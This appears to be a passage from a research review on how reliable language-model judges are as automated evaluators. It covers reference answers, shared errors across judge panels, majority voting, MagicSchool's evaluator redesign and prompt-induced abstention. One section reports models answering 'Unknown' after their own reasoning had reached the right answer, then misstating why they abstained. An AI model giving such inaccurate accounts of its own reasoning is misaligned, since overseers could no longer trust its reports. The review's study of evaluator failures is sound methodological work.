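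*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) provides a more relevant test, because the judges in *No Free Labels* are now old. It used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of cell, and a program computed the reference answer to each from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, answered every question. One used only the model's memory, four searched published papers, and one searched papers and queried the database. Of their 4,530 answers, 79.6% were wrong.

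Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models judged each answer under three conditions: with the answer key, with the material the system had retrieved, and with only the question and the answer.

| Judge | What it saw | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Reported failure rate (true rate 79.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
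| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% | 37.9% |

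The small judges were far too lenient without the key. Opus 5.5 was much better, and the failure rate it reported was off by less than three points, but mostly because its errors cancelled out. With only the question and answer, it passed about 400 wrong answers and failed about 280 correct ones, and 38% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

The judge, Opus 5.5, rejected three in ten right answers, which the total of 77.0% does not show. At the same error rates, it would report a failure rate of about 37% for a model that really failed 10% of the time. The two kinds of error therefore need separate figures, given as shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers. Opus 5.5 rejected a larger share of right answers than it passed of wrong ones. Raw counts would make it look mainly lenient, because most of the answers were wrong and it therefore had more false passes than false rejections.

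The judge's error rate also varied between systems. Opus 5.5 passed 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from the systems that searched papers, but 46.6% of those from the system that could query the database. That system's true failure rate, 47.4%, was the lowest of the six, but the judge reported 33.6%. Some of its wrong answers came from queries that calculated a mean instead of a median, and others from queries that counted cells made with a mixture of tin and lead as lead-free. The resulting figures came from real data and looked reasonable. All six systems used the same model, so the difference came from the way they found their answers.

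Giving the judge the queries and their results lowered the share of wrong answers it passed to 26.0%. The reported failure rate was then 47.8%, almost exactly the true rate, but only because the judge also rejected 24.2% of the right answers.

Both small judges wrongly ranked the system that relied on memory alone first when they saw only questions and answers, even though it was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers. Under the same conditions, Opus 5.5 ordered 13 of the 15 pairs of systems correctly.

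These questions are unusually hard to judge without an answer key because many ask for a statistic drawn from hundreds of papers, which no model could recall or work out from a few passages. Opus 5.5 did little better than chance on comparisons between materials and trends over time. It also passed 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper. Such papers report figures for many devices, so a plausible efficiency for the wrong device is hard to detect from the answer alone.

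### What the judge needs to see

Evaluators without a reference answer may still have facts from which a judge could work one out. Kumar and colleagues compared giving a judge the reference answer with giving it such facts, using HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions that each have a right answer and an invented one. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed both answers to 500 questions. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

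| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 |
| A passage with the relevant facts | 0.852 |
| The reference answer | 0.919 |

The researchers ran this comparison three times and got nearly identical results. Most of the benefit came from giving the judge the facts, whether in the reference or the passage. The reference helped more than the passage partly because right answers in this dataset repeat the reference, so the judge can accept them by matching the words. The judge caught 88% of the invented answers with the reference and 85% with the passage, a smaller difference than in the overall scores.

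A more expensive judge didn't make up for missing facts. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, had a list price 17 times that of the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the judges saw only the claim, their balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587. When they also saw the document, the range was 0.775 to 0.795. This test favours the document by design, because the judge must decide whether a claim agrees with a text it may never have seen. The results are weaker evidence about questions of general knowledge or mathematics, where a better model has more of the facts or can derive them.

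A judge can work well without a solution when it can derive the answer itself. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared judges' marks with human marks on structured physics problems. Without the solution, Gemini's marks had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human marks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports using a judge to rank answers to such problems.

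### Hard requests and subtle errors

Errors are also hard to see in tasks with several steps. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on plans for AI agents that do office work, such as managing contracts. Each plan lists which software tools to call, in what order, and with what inputs. The benchmark has 3,808 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The researchers made tasks harder by making the requests vaguer without changing the correct plans.

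Five models wrote plans, and six judges marked each plan on its choice of tools, inputs, order and coverage of the request. Every mark was 0, 0.5 or 1. A program scored the same four aspects by comparing the plan with the correct one. Alignment is the average of 1 − |p − v| over all the marks, given as a percentage, where p is the program's score and v is the judge's mark.

Alignment fell as the requests became harder, about 1.5 times as fast when the judges had no correct plan to refer to. Verma and colleagues report that all six judges were in a narrow band of 77% to 82% on hard requests without a reference. The detailed results range from 69% to 85%, depending on which model wrote the plans. For each of those models, the judges' results spanned only 0.6 to 4.3 points, even though the judges ranged from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4.

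Verma and colleagues see this mainly as a ceiling set by the difficulty of the task, but the scoring may explain part of it. Their prompt for judges without a reference made 1 the default mark, and a judge that always gives 1 has an alignment of 1 − |p − 1|, which equals p. Judges that find few faults therefore have an alignment near the plans' average score, however capable they are.

The researchers tested the effect of the prompt by changing the default mark to 0.5. Alignment rose by at most one point on plans from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest. The original prompt had evidently led judges to give bad plans too much credit. Reasoning before the verdict changed results by at most 0.3 points in any comparison for QwQ-32B, the only judge on which they tested it.

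A judge can also miss errors on a problem it can solve. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models translate programming problems into formal specifications, which define the valid inputs and correct outputs in logic. Errors in these specifications can be small. For example, a specification might accept any position where a number appears in a list when the problem asks for the first.

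Agarwal and colleagues checked each specification by running it on official test cases from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and on inputs that contestants had written to break each other's programs. They then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. It accepted 49 of 191 (26%) that the tests had shown to be wrong.

The main reason probably wasn't that the model couldn't solve the problems. Of 187 problems for which the same model had written a wrong specification and each input had only one correct output, it solved 153 in Python. A model that can answer a question may therefore still fail to judge an answer in another form, although this model was also judging its own work.

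### Judges that are too strict

Some judges reject answers they can't verify. On HaluEval QA, the judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* flagged 54% of the right answers when it saw the question and answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer without the question. Its balanced accuracy was also 0.145 higher without the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own belief about the answer and use that belief as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

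The same judge was even stricter with news summaries. Without the original article, it flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones, so measuring only how many errors it caught would overstate its accuracy. With the article, it flagged 84% of the incorrect sentences and 31% of the correct ones, so the article helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

This judge was probably stricter than an ordinary one because its instructions listed the kinds of error to look for and, on the summaries, an error counted if the judge raised it in any of three attempts. Evaluators' instructions can therefore influence whether a judge more often wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers, much as the default mark did in *AgentJudgeBench*.

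### When a reference misleads

On the news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary made its verdicts worse.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Incorrect sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

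Two good summaries of an article can include different facts. The judge appears to have treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, even when it could have found the fact in the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. They tested only one judge on one set of summaries, but repeating the two reference conditions gave almost the same scores.

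Other kinds of task show a similar pattern. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a reference raised the accuracy of the judge Kev-4B to 88.0% on questions with a checkable answer. On tests of whether a response follows precise instructions, the same judge was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% of the time with a checklist.

Even a factual question can have more right answers than its reference lists. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a reference-based judge graded 624 answers, passing 5 wrong ones and rejecting 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. An answer that matches such a reference is therefore very likely to be right, but one that doesn't match still needs checking against the facts.

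In *AgentJudgeBench*, giving judges the correct plan improved some of them but made two of the strongest worse. Average alignment fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because of the marks for order. Verma and colleagues believe that these judges penalized plans that would have worked but ordered the calls differently. In a follow-up experiment on hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 84.6% without a reference and 78.9% with either the correct plan or a plan from an unrelated task. If Gemini had been comparing each answer with the reference, the unrelated plan should have lowered alignment far more than the correct one, so the mere presence of a reference may have changed how it marked.

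The program's scores are also imperfect. In a check of 120 tasks, a human annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of marks overall but only 82.5% of marks for inputs, because the program penalized extra inputs that the annotator considered acceptable.

A wrong reference can do more harm. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the inputs that agents give to software tools. Across four judges and two benchmarks, replacing the correct value in the reference with a wrong one lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. In the physics study, a false solution led judges to give some correct answers almost no marks.

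*Judging Against the Reference* reports the opposite problem with factual questions. When its researchers replaced the reference answer with the name of a different person or thing, judges often disregarded the replacement and relied on what they had learned in training. The two results may be compatible, because a judge's training is likely to cover famous people but not the right value for an input in someone else's software. If so, a wrong answer key would do the most damage on questions that training doesn't cover, where the judge most needs a key.

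### Passing known failures

A judge given a correct reference might still not use it. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 rare medical cases. Clinicians wrote several versions of each case with progressively less information, and two models gave their reasoning and a final diagnosis for each version. Physicians then scored the results from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including diagnostic accuracy and use of evidence.

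The researchers collected 142 clear failures from the results that physicians had scored 0.25 or lower. They gave four judges the full case, the scoring guide, the model's complete output and the correct diagnosis. A judge's score of 0.75 or higher counted as approval.

| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
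| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |

Only the judge built for medicine approved everything. In one case, a model's reasoning contained signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final diagnosis was duodenal atresia, a blockage in the intestine just beyond it. The automated judges gave the answer full marks, while the physicians gave it zero. Ajmal M. and colleagues blame fluent, well-organized explanations that make a wrong conclusion look sound.

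All four judges were small or old, and they did far worse than Opus 5.5, which passed only 0.1% of wrong answers when it had the key. The tasks also differed. The solar-cell judges checked whether a short answer was within a stated tolerance of a computed value, while the medical judges scored pages of reasoning on criteria that the correct diagnosis only partly settles. The medical test also included no good answers, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

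## Whether judge errors are random or shared

Taking the majority verdict from several runs of a judge, or from several judges, can correct random errors but not errors that most of the runs or judges share. Random errors occur because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may accept an answer in one run and reject it in the next. Other errors recur in every run, for example because the judge lacks a fact. Using several judges may not correct these errors, because other models may lack the same fact.

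Suppose a judge rejects a certain wrong answer in 70% of runs. A single run misses the error 30% of the time, but the majority of 11 runs misses it only 8% of the time. If the judge rejects the answer in only 30% of runs, taking the majority of 11 raises the miss rate from 70% to 92%. Voting therefore makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) states formally that a judge's bias doesn't shrink with more calls.

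### How often a judge changes its verdict

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. Each judge scored every response ten times, with moderate randomness in its output. For the most consistent judges, 70% to 80% of scores matched the judge's most common score for that response, compared with only 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

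The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 even to the worse response in each pair. Ties were common as a result. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 42%. For InternLM2.5 20B the figures were 17% and 69%. The judges were rating general quality, not correctness, but the same bunching would make a failure count unreliable. When most scores lie within a point or two of each other, a small change in the cut-off or small random changes in the scores can move many answers between pass and fail.

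Girrbach and colleagues remove the randomness by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7, the result is always 7.6. This improved the judges' average accuracy at picking the better response by up to five points. The method can't help when the judge gives most of the probability to the wrong score.

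In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, repeating each judgment 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the tasks had rates above 20%. Close comparisons like these probably produce more reversals than clearly right or wrong answers would.

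Yagubyan estimates that it takes about 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. This helps in choosing enough runs for a stable verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict is correct. More runs with one prompt and one model would not reveal that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, or that the two judges agreed on only 76% of tasks.

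### Why a consistent judge may be inaccurate

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models rated each response three times. Llama-3-8B was more consistent, repeating its score exactly for 97.3% of responses compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings. In mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama's scores and 0.51 for Qwen's.

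More elaborate reliability statistics can mislead in the same way. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines one that exam designers use, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient or KR-20. It measures whether the questions in an exam tend to rank the candidates similarly. When evaluators apply it to a judge, the answers take the place of candidates, and the points on a marking checklist take the place of exam questions. With K checklist points whose verdicts have an average correlation of ρ̄, the coefficient is roughly

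KR-20 ≈ Kρ̄ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ̄)

Nothing in this formula compares a verdict with the truth.

To show the consequence, Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. He chose which claims each answer included, so he knew the right verdict on every claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the right ones. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that value doesn't show that a judge is mediocre.

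Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones shows error patterns that KR-20 alone can't. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. The errors also clustered, with five of the 130 checklist points accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. KR-20 would have averaged 0.470 if errors at the same rates had been scattered at random, but the clustering raised it to 0.522. A judge that repeats its mistakes can therefore look more reliable than one that makes them at random.

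The choice of answers matters even more. In Zhu's simulations, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 between 0.01 and 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7%. He used only one judge and one artificial set of answers, but the argument doesn't depend on either, because a coefficient calculated from one judge's verdicts can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the answers.

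Models can also be consistently wrong when they answer questions themselves. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and several altered versions of each, such as ones with different wording or reordered options. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only the consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, so consistency is some evidence of correctness, but most of the errors would have remained. Neither model was judging answers, but a judge that checks an answer by working out its own could carry the same errors into its verdicts.

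### What independent errors would predict

Using several different judges could remove errors that are peculiar to one of them. The classic argument is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of three judges is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, and a vote of nine such judges would be right about 98% of the time. Errors are independent when knowing that one judge is wrong about an answer doesn't make it more likely that another is wrong too.

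Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judge errors are random or shared, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli also simulated how well the panel would have done if each judge had kept its own error rates, which were higher on harder pairs, but the judges had erred independently.

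| | Independent errors | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | about 94% | 72.0% |
| Error rate when all nine judges agreed | about 0.02% | 9.1% |

The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar datasets. But finding the best judge requires labelled answers, so an evaluator without any might still prefer a panel to a randomly chosen judge.

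Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes. If φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

independent ones. With nine judges and φ̄ = 0.391, this is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ̄, or about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a statistical model to infer which judges were reliable, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

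Mistakes in the human labels can't explain the whole result. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a majority of 100 people can be wrong about an ambiguous sentence, but on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. The result also matters for methods that estimate error rates from several judges without labels, since many of them assume that the judges' errors are independent.

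Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found that models from different providers shared confident errors more often than chance would predict. Agreement can therefore help an evaluator decide which judges to examine further, but it can't replace that examination. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, use agreement this way to screen judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They keep the judges whose scores resemble those of two commercial models, and leave experts to check whether the scores are right.

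### Confident errors that other judges repeat

Models that work differently might make more independent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five models judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

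The Decider was much more consistent than accurate. When the researchers sent it the same requests twice, a few minutes apart, it returned identical verdicts and probabilities every time. But its verdicts matched the human ratings only 41% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of texts.

Rao and Callison-Burch then collected the Decider's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all, and checked whether the three language models would have corrected them. In 73 of the 84 cases, the median of the three models' ratings matched the Decider's wrong answer. The same was true for 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors.

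Even judges that err independently will sometimes agree on a wrong answer. If most judges rarely give top marks, for example, they will often give the same low rating. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to other texts that people had scored the same on that criterion. At those rates, 48% of the individual verdicts would have repeated the Decider's errors, but 86.5% did. Three independent judges, each with a 48% chance of repeating an error, would form a wrong majority in roughly 40 of the 84 cases, so a vote would have had a reasonable chance of correcting the rest.

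Some of these errors may not be real errors. On the six sets with several human raters per text, the raters were unanimous in only 5 of the Decider's 72 cases, so a different rating might have been defensible in many of the others. Answers to medical questions provide a cleaner test, because the physicians were unanimous on all 12 of the Decider's sampled errors and on 11 of Jev's. On these errors, the language models repeated 16 of 36 verdicts for the Decider and 32 of 36 for Jev. If errors were independent, we would expect about 9 and 10. Judges therefore still share errors where the right answer is clear, though the extent varies a great deal between judges.

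The errors were also selected because the judges were confident in them, and agreement between judges was highest on such errors. Across all of Jev's errors on the graded texts, agreement exceeded the level expected from independent judges by a smaller margin, between 9 and 34 points. Even so, no panel that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best single judge. Replacing the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies reduced the rate at which the Decider's confident errors were repeated only to 80%.

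### Panels when failures are rare

Shared errors do the most damage when failures are rare, because even a small false-alarm rate can then produce more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a judge flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It raises 65 flags, 16 for wrong answers and 49 for right ones. About three out of four flags are therefore false alarms that waste reviewers' time.

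An evaluator could require three runs to agree before raising a flag. If the runs err independently, all three flag a right answer with probability 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, so there are almost no false alarms. But all three flag a wrong answer with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so the evaluator misses about half of the real failures. If the errors are fully shared, every run flags the same 65 answers and the extra runs change nothing.

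Real judges probably fall between these extremes. In the table's partly shared case, a hypothetical judge flags 2% of right answers every time and another 6% half the time. It also flags 60% of wrong answers every time and the other 40% half the time. On average, a single run still flags 5% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones.

| Rule | Errors between runs | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Reported failure rate (true rate 2%) |
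|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | | 16 | 49 | 25% | 6.5% |
| Two of three | Independent | 18 | 7 | 72% | 2.5% |
| Three of three | Independent | 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 1.0% |
| Three of three | Partly shared | 13 | 27 | 33% | 4.0% |
| Three of three | Fully shared | 16 | 49 | 25% | 6.5% |

The best rule depends on what the flags are for. If errors are independent, almost all the flags under a unanimity rule are real failures, but the reported failure rate is half the true rate. A simple majority finds more failures than a single run and comes closest to the true rate, but more than a quarter of its flags are false.

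A panel can also require every judge to accept an answer before it passes. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on 492 database queries written by six open models. They checked each query by running it on ten databases, then tried every possible panel of the same six models as judges. Larger panels passed fewer wrong queries but also rejected more right ones.

Combining judges into small panels helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. The best single judge had a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of just under 0.4, and the best panels of two or three were only slightly higher. If three judges with independent errors each accepted 95% of right queries and 57% of wrong ones (J = 0.38), they would unanimously accept 86% of right queries and 19% of wrong ones (J = 0.67). Panels of the same size also performed quite differently depending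 on which models they included.

### MagicSchool's unanimous panels

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of rare failures on a large scale at MagicSchool, an American company that makes AI tools for teachers and students. The company has 21 automated evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mishandled sign of distress. Staff read the flagged responses and decide whether to change the product. A second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use and did not confirm 94% of them.

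Some of the false alarms clearly had a shared cause. After a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't changed. Running the upgraded evaluator several times would have produced mostly the same false alarms.

The team made three changes:

- A panel runs one judge model up to five times and raises a flag only if every run fails the response. Split cases go into a lower-priority "minority report".
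- Each evaluator uses whichever of three judge models worked best for it.
- Softer rubrics reserve a failure for clear and serious cases. The evaluator for excessive praise used to fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's work. It now requires at least five, and the praise must crowd out the teaching.

The team compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 artificial test cases, most of them designed to be borderline but acceptable. The old evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real problems, a precision of 0.6%. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were real problems, a precision of 49%.

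The improvement is more certain than the exact figures. The team chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision on other cases may be lower. The team also used fixed rules to check some of the old flags but reviewed all the new ones by hand, which may explain some of the rise from 24 real flags to 43.

Unanimous panels don't appear to have been the main cause of the drop in flags. In an early trial on three evaluators, the team kept the rubrics fixed and increased the number of runs from one to three, which reduced flags by about 40%. If false alarms had been independent across runs, they would have almost disappeared. The drop is similar to the one in the partly shared example above, where flags fall from 65 to 40, so a large part of MagicSchool's false alarms probably recurred in every run. Five of the final evaluators use only one run, including the one for reading level,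 whose flag rate fell from 11.3% to zero. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude from their records that the rubric changes mattered most, although they didn't test each change separately.

A judge that applies a bad rule consistently will repeat the same error. If it must fail any response with three phrases of praise, for example, it will flag the same warm but useful feedback every time, and only changing the rule will stop it. Changing the rule also changes what counts as a failure, so failure rates from before and after the change aren't comparable.

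### What the egregious cases leave out

To check that the softer evaluators still caught serious problems, the team assembled 570 artificial responses with egregious failures. It used a language model to generate most kinds of failure, but wrote the safety-critical ones by hand with some help from another model. One response ignores a student's statement about self-harm and comments only on the essay. The new evaluators caught all 570. Before the changes, some evaluators had missed a few, and the one for mathematical errors had caught only 73%.

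The set can't show how the evaluators handle subtler failures, because human reviewers checked every case and dropped any that seemed borderline. Several language models also had to agree that each remaining case was a failure, which favours cases that such judges recognise easily. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and describe the result as a check on obvious failures, not an estimate of the share of all failures caught.

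If a panel fails a response only when every run of the judge fails it, the panel can catch nearly all obvious failures and still miss most subtle ones. When a judge catches an obvious failure in 99% of runs, five independent runs all catch it 95% of the time. When it catches a subtle failure in half of its runs, all five catch it only 3% of the time. The panel would miss fewer subtle failures if the runs shared errors, but the rubrics increase the misses because several now require the judge to pass a response if the violation is a matter of judgment.

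The team found some less obvious failures. In one test case, a student mentioned, while discussing schoolwork, having written a note the night before, and the AI's reply didn't acknowledge it. The team rejected candidate settings for the student-safety evaluator that passed this reply. But nobody labelled the 2,410 test cases that the new evaluators didn't flag. If 1% of them contained a failure, the evaluators would have missed 24, and their precision would still be 49%.

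MagicSchool can accept this because it uses the flags to decide what its staff should read, and staff time is limited. Estimating a failure rate would require people to label some of the responses that passed. If 1% of those were failures, a random sample of 300 would contain only about three. Sampling more heavily from the minority report would probably find more failures with the same effort, because at least one run has already flagged each of those responses. The estimate would then have to be adjusted for the uneven sampling.

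## What an "uncertain" verdict means

MagicSchool finds doubtful cases by comparing several runs of a judge. A judge whose prompt allows three verdicts can mark them in a single run by replying "uncertain", which evaluators usually score as 0.5. But a score of 0.5 can arise in at least five ways, and not all of them involve uncertainty about the verdict.

| Cause | Example | What should replace the 0.5 |
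|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks knowledge | It doesn't know who won a local chess tournament, so it can't tell whether the name in the answer is right. | 0 or 1, once the judge has the result |
| The question is ambiguous | "What is the population of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. | 0 or 1, once the question says which |
| The answer is partly right | Asked for the two moons of Mars, the model names Phobos and Europa. | Nothing, because half credit is the right score |
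| The prompt invites hedging | The judge would call the answer correct if it had two choices, but replies "uncertain" when it has three. | The verdict it gives with two choices |
| A later rule overrides the judge | The judge rejects the answer, but a program changes the verdict because the judge cited no source. | The judge's original verdict, if it was sound |

A score of 0.5 that means "unsure" is a probability, and it is accurate if about half of the answers that receive it are right. A 0.5 that means "half right" is partial credit, which is accurate if the answer contains half of what the question asked for.

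Suppose a model names the winners of 100 chess tournaments and gets 80 right, but the judge knows none of the results and replies "uncertain" every time, so the average score is 0.5. Another model answers 100 questions like the one about Mars, each time with one right item and one wrong one, and also averages 0.5. If both judges then receive the correct answers, the first average rises to 0.8 and the second stays at 0.5.

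An evaluator who has only the scores can't tell these cases apart. The judge's instructions show what the evaluator meant by "uncertain", but they don't rule out the other causes.

### How an extra option causes abstention

Some "uncertain" replies depend more on the prompt than on what the model knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three low-cost commercial models on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem stated some facts and a conclusion, and the model had to decide whether the conclusion was true or false. With "Unknown" as a third choice, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, although every problem had a definite answer. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 60%. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" for 69% of the problems in one set, and its accuracy there fell from 62% to 23%.

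Each model then answered the problems on which it had chosen "Unknown" again, this time without that option. The models averaged about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could evidently solve some of these problems, but perhaps not most. If a model solves a share k of the problems and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 66% when k is about a third.

"Unknown" carried some information. When the option was available, the models were right on about 91% of the problems they answered, so the ones they avoided were harder for them. But the option seems to have made them avoid too many.

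When Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because nobody could, the models answered that nobody could in 94.6% to 100% of cases. But according to an automatic check, their written reasoning had reached the right answer in 41% of cases before they replied "Unknown". A judge's stated reason for an "uncertain" verdict may be just as unreliable.

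The models chose the option almost as often when it was labelled with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", instead of "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". In three further runs, the models abstained every time on 66% of these problems, compared with about 8% expected if the runs were independent. A majority vote would therefore keep most of the unnecessary abstentions.

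These models were answering questions, not judging answers. Like those questions, the three-way judging prompt asks whether a statement is right and allows a noncommittal answer, so judges could plausibly hedge in the same way. But the logic problems came from collections in which "Unknown" is sometimes correct because the facts don't settle the conclusion. The models may have been mistakenly claiming that the facts were insufficient rather than expressing doubt about themselves, which would also explain why they blamed the problem. The effect nearly vanished on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, the smallest GPT 5.4 model was less cautious when it checked answers than when it gave them.

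An evaluator can check whether a judge overuses "uncertain" by rerunning those cases with only two verdicts allowed and comparing a sample of the results with human labels. If the forced verdicts are right far more than half the time, the judge was returning "uncertain" for answers it could assess.

### Judges that can decline to give a score

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had judges score, from 1 to 10, answers to questions about images. They altered the items, for example by deleting the question or replacing the image with a black one, and checked whether the scores changed as they should. In one experiment, they also let three judges reply "N/A" when an answer was impossible to assess. The table shows how often each judge did so.

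| Change to the item | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Question removed | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Both removed | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Unrelated question | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Harmless changes only | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All types of change | 17.2% | 26.1% | 6.5% |

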